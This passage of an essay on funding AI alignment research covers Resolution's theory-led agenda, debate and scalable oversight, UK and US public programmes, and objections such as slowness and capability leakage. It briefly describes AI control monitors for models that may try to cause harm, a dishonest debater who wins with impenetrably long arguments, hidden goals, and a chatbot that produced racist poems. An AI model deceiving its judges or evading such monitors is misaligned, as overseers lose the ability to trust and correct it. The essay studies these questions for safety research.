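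Coefficient is currently Resolution's only funder. Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because "we might need to yell" if it finds only obstacles. It also thinks that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that it would be hard to avoid the same narrowing if it worked there. But staying independent of the companies may become harder as Resolution grows. It names the OpenAI Foundation and people made rich by Anthropic's share sale among the likely sources of new charitable money. Donors whose wealth depends on the value of AI companies might be less keen to hear that alignment is not working.

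### Is theory a better check than a rising score?

Resolution argues that theorists have more ways to discover their mistakes than researchers who try to raise a benchmark score. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Catching mistakes matters to them because they want AI systems to do much of the research, and those systems can produce wrong ideas faster than people can read them.

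One problem they will study is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise AI that is too capable for people to check alone. In one version, called debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. Experiments can't yet show how this would work with a superintelligence. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that today's models lose accuracy after a few rounds of argument, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours. A theorist can write down a mathematical model of two very capable debaters and ask whether arguing honestly would win. Resolution hopes to prove an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that with enough training time and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level.

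Debate also provides the best example against relying on theory, because researchers discovered one of its problems through an experiment on people. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not studied them. She found and fixed flaws in the rules until she reached one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say that there must be one somewhere, and the judge was not convinced. Theorists have since found this problem easy to model, but nobody has a good solution.

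Resolution's more careful claim is that theory and experiment together filter out more false progress than either does alone. Suppose that one in ten ideas from an automated researcher is good, and that an experiment passes 80% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones, like the poor test in the earlier example. Among the ideas that pass, the share that are good is

0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%

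Now add a theoretical check with the same error rates that makes its mistakes independently. Among the ideas that pass both, the share rises to

0.1 × 0.8² ÷ (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.3²) ≈ 44%

The second check is useful even though it is no better than the first, but using both rejects 36% of the good ideas instead of 20%. If the same bad ideas pass both checks, the second adds nothing. This could happen if an experiment and a theorem rest on the same mistaken assumption about how networks learn.

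A proof guarantees only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Resolution will make assumptions about training, prove results from them, and try to bring real training closer to those assumptions. It does not expect to prove that real neural networks are safe. Its founders admit that their theories will be toy models and that experiments could always add to the confidence a proof gives. They also suspect that choosing good definitions is the hardest part of mathematics, and a proof checker can't verify that a definition of "safe" is the right one.

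So theory probably offers a better check on whether an argument is valid, which is useful now that AI systems can do serious mathematics. That check doesn't establish whether the argument describes a real model, which is the validation problem again. Irving distrusts easy generalisation because of his work at DeepMind on Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

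### Can government keep its alignment researchers?

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gave family reasons for moving back to California, called his job at the institute his favourite so far, and said he would stay on as an adviser. He also thought bureaucratic friction there had eased over time, because teams that got results earned more freedom. His account doesn't support treating Resolution as proof that governments can't keep talented researchers.

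His reasons don't explain why colleagues joined him, and Resolution expected more of the institute's alignment researchers to follow. Resolution offers a large team working on the same problem and much higher pay than charities and universities normally offer, although it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. A government department would find either hard to copy. The institute has lost part of one team and still has over 100 technical staff, but a programme that depends on a few experts can stop when they leave.

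The UK may also have benefited from its spending. The founders from the institute and from Timaeus had worked together before, and they cite that experience as one of their main reasons for joining forces. If Ashish Arora and his colleagues are right that public science helps companies more through the people it trains than through its papers, this is a success of a kind. Most of the benefit may go to California, but a method that made superintelligence safer would help people in Britain wherever it was invented.

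### Which public programmes have money

The US counterpart to the UK institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a budget of about $10 million a year in mid-2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends expanding it into CAISI+, which would test models for dangerous abilities, advise the president in an emergency, and fund research on alignment and control. CAISI+ would need secure computers to examine companies' models without exposing them to theft. The proposal includes an independent review after three years, which would need a way to judge the research. Congress would need to provide new money for nearly all of the proposal.

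Britain has several programmes besides the Alignment Project. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes one of them, Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million, about twice the Alignment Project's total. Much of it pays for mathematicians and computer scientists to develop languages in which people, and later AI systems, can describe part of the world, state what counts as safe, and attach a proof that a computer can check, showing that a controller meets the standard. The programme concentrates on systems that people can specify this way, such as software and machinery, so its success would not show how to align a general-purpose model.

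According to *Grants*, the institute also runs a Challenge Fund for work on AI security, including misuse and cyberattacks. An earlier scheme, now closed to new applicants, supported 20 projects on how AI might disrupt society.

| Programme | Country | Money | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK, with partners | £27 million, partly private | First round awarded; no similar round expected in 2026 |
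| Safeguarded AI | UK | £59 million | Projects under way |
| Challenge Fund | UK | £50,000–£200,000 a project | Opened in March 2025 |
| AI Security Institute's own work | UK | £120 million extra | Announced in October 2026 |
| CAISI | US | About $10 million a year in mid-2025 | Operating |
| CAISI+ | US | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year | Proposal without funding |

Most of the money in the table pays for testing, security and verification, which produce results that an official can describe to a minister. A small part, £27 million, goes to open-ended alignment research, and governments supplied only some of that.

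### What public or shared money could add

When OpenAI announced its $7.5 million grant, it made the case for outside funding. It wrote that independent teams should explore theoretical ideas that may not suit any one company's plans, and that such work would matter most if today's main methods fail to scale. OpenAI has an obvious interest in sounding generous. Still, it is a potential beneficiary making the spillover argument, and it admits that the companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of research.

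Independence adds variety as well as criticism. Irving thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on some mixture of training a model's character, having models help to supervise models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will. Imagine three approaches, each with a 30% chance of success. If they all succeed or fail for the same reasons, the chance that at least one works is still 30%. If they are independent, it is

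1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Real approaches are never fully independent, but even a partly different one can add more than another team on the same path.

Public bodies can also build tools that competing companies share. The AI Security Institute released ControlArena, a free library for experiments on AI control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Irving reported in 2025 that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using it. He says that no developer had such defences in place when the institute began this research, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors of this kind. The institute may have had little to do with those decisions, but it was working on the problem before the companies had a product that needed such defences.

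Patience is a weaker argument for government funding than it seems. Although a state can in theory wait fifteen years for a result, the institute dropped its plan for a second round about six months after announcing it. Coefficient is deliberately impatient too, because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that money given now is worth more than money given later. A public fund would be patient only if the government committed the money in advance, for instance through the five-year authorisation that the CAISI+ proposal recommends.

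A charity can provide much of this as well as a government can. Irving distinguishes work that benefits from being inside government from work that benefits only from being independent. The institute's testing of new models is the first kind, because the results reach ministers quickly and the institute has priority access to leading models. A proof about debate would be just as good if a charity paid for it.

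### The case against, and the best replies

Slowness is the easiest objection to document. The UK institute took almost seven months from opening applications to announcing the winners. Coefficient confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation, and it took 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

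The comparison is a little unfair, since the institute had to compare 800 proposals from strangers while still raising money, and Coefficient was considering one group with well-known leaders. A public fund must also give outsiders a fair chance. Even so, government could copy some of this speed with little loss by making small grants quickly and saving long reviews for large ones. When nobody can measure what a project will achieve, extra months of review may make a funder more confident without telling it much more about the project.

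Outsiders may also lack the models they need. Irving used to believe this, and when he left DeepMind he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside a company. He now calls that a bad take, because only some of the work needs a company's full training system or complete access to the internals of its best model. Theory, experiments on open models and studies of human judges need much less access.

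The reply has limits, because Resolution plans to automate its research and wants to use the strongest models to do it. Companies now keep some of these models to themselves for long periods. Resolution expects it may need expensive security before anyone will share them, which is one reason it wanted to be large. The 60 teams in the Alignment Project can't each build that security, but a government institute could build it once for all of them. This may be a better use of public money than another round of small grants.

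Critics of government funding worry most about how research is chosen. In one online debate, a researcher said they would rather alignment had no funding than public funding. They argued that politicians can't judge the work and so rely on experts. If money has filled the field with people doing useless research, those people will be the experts, and they will define success as whatever they already do. The researcher thought cancer research had survived a similar problem because clinical trials, which have no equivalent in alignment, eventually show which drugs work.

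This is a serious argument, and the lack of a validated measure strengthens it. However, Irving's team and outside reviewers, not politicians, chose the Alignment Project's winners, and a charity would have asked many of the same people. Private funders can't see the outcome either, and another participant in the debate, who had talked to several, thought they mostly judged by superficial signs. The same person pointed to France, which pays for mathematics publicly and, by their count, has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals against 15 for the United States. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs, so the example suggests that public funding works well where experts can recognise success. It doesn't resolve the problem for alignment, where progress can't yet be measured. The best protection is probably to have several funders with different tastes, so that no single group's idea of good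 research takes over.

Public money is also less needed than it was. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution likewise reports a shortage of experienced researchers, and admits that it may make this worse by hiring them while taking on few beginners. If people are scarcer than money, another large grant may mostly raise salaries. But Irving was short of £13–17 million for promising projects as recently as November 2025, and charitable funding can end if one donor changes its mind. Governments could ease the shortage of researchers by funding doctoral students and junior posts, which they already know how to do.

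Taxpayers may be subsidising companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI paid £5.6 million and can use the results of £27 million of research. If OpenAI would have done the work anyway, the public has saved it money. But the amounts are tiny. The whole Alignment Project's budget would have paid for about 18 hours of Anthropic's computing at the rate it spent in the first half of 2026. A subsidy also does little harm if the fund chooses research that the companies would not do themselves. For a much larger programme, a levy on the companies would be fairer, with no role for them in choosing the research.

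*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary version of this. A neutral matchmaker would help AI companies share data and computing power, charge them a fee equal to the extra danger from the resulting faster progress, and spend the fee on alignment. Companies would join because a deal through the matchmaker would cost less than arranging one themselves. The fee depends on the size of a possible catastrophe and on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Nobody can measure either, so the matchmaker would have to guess both.

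The same paper contains the most worrying objection to any kind of funding, public or private. Some alignment research also makes AI more capable. In Kapelko's model a share ρ of the work leaks in this way:

growth in safety knowledge = α × (1 − ρ) × money

extra growth in capabilities = κ × ρ × money

Here α and κ are how effectively money produces each kind of progress. To simplify, suppose that a pound spent on capabilities does *k* times as much harm as a pound spent on safety does good. Funding then helps only if

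ρ < 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

The fund does harm once the leak passes half if *k* is 1, or a fifth if *k* is 4, and beyond that point a bigger budget makes the harm worse. Kapelko estimates the leak, ρ, from how closely safety scores follow general capability, using Ren and his colleagues' method for detecting safetywashing. This is a weak proxy, because a benchmark's correlation with capability doesn't show how much of a research budget leaks.

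None of the institute's five published questions covers this danger. Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether one of their changes helps networks train faster and perform better, which any AI company would welcome even if it didn't make training easier to steer. Their project may still be worth funding, since companies already spend so much on faster training that one grant is unlikely to change the pace. A fund can also favour work with little commercial use, such as ways to detect hidden goals. Resolution plans to publish quickly and openly by default, but only after checking whether a result could do harm as well as good. The institute could make a similar check before funding research by asking each applicant who would want the result if alignment were not a concern.
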